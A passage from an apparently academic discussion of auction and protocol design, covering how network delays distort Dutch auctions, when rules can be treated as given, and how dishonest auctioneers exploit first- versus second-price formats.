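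Suppose the price of a crate of fish starts at 100 and falls by 1 every second. One bidder sees each price immediately and plans to accept at 60. Another sees it three seconds late and plans to accept at 62. In an auction room, where both see each price at once, the second bidder would buy the crate for 62. On the network, the true price is 59 by the time that bidder's screen shows 62, and the first bidder has already bought the crate for 60, so the seller receives 2 less. The first bidder may not want the fish, since it can immediately offer the crate to the slower bidder for 62, while the slower bidder's screen still shows 63.

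If the slower bidder knows about the delay, it can accept when its screen shows 65. But if delays vary, it has to guess when to accept, and bidders may start paying for faster connections. The game in which a bidder only chooses a price leaves all of this out.

Binmore and Vulkan say that changing the technology to fit the model is often impossible or too expensive. They suggest working out how the problem affects the model, then changing some details of the protocol if the problem gives agents a reason to behave in ways that make the protocol inefficient. Here, the seller could replace the Dutch auction with a first-price sealed-bid auction, which is equivalent in theory, and set a deadline that allows for the slowest connection. Security and the identity of the bidders can cause similar problems, and Binmore and Vulkan expect designers to learn the full extent of these only when they build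 the system.

### When the separation is useful

Designers can safely treat the rules as given when the agents cannot influence whatever enforces them. This was nearly true of British Telecom's departments, if none of their agents could alter the software that carried their offers. It was less true of the seller who set her reserve price after reading the bids, because she both took part in the auction and applied its rules. Only the two farmers' own expectations enforce their rule, so it cannot be in force before they behave in a certain way.

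A designer can often deal with a weak enforcer by treating it as another agent. In the purchasing example, the clerk becomes a third agent who chooses what to announce, and the rules include only what nobody can change, such as the fact that the clerk tosses the coin in private. The formula *V*(*p*, *B*) then applies to the larger game. But the designer also has to predict the clerk's behaviour. The designer has less control over the result too, because a buyer can rewrite the rules more easily than make a clerk honest.

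Different protocols also reward different kinds of dishonesty. In a second-price auction, a dishonest auctioneer can invent a bid just below the highest one, which has the same effect as raising the reserve price. This would achieve nothing in a first-price auction, but the auctioneer there can tell a favoured bidder what its rival has bid, so that the favoured bidder can win by bidding slightly more. The same information is useless to a bidder in a second-price auction, because the bidder has a dominant strategy.
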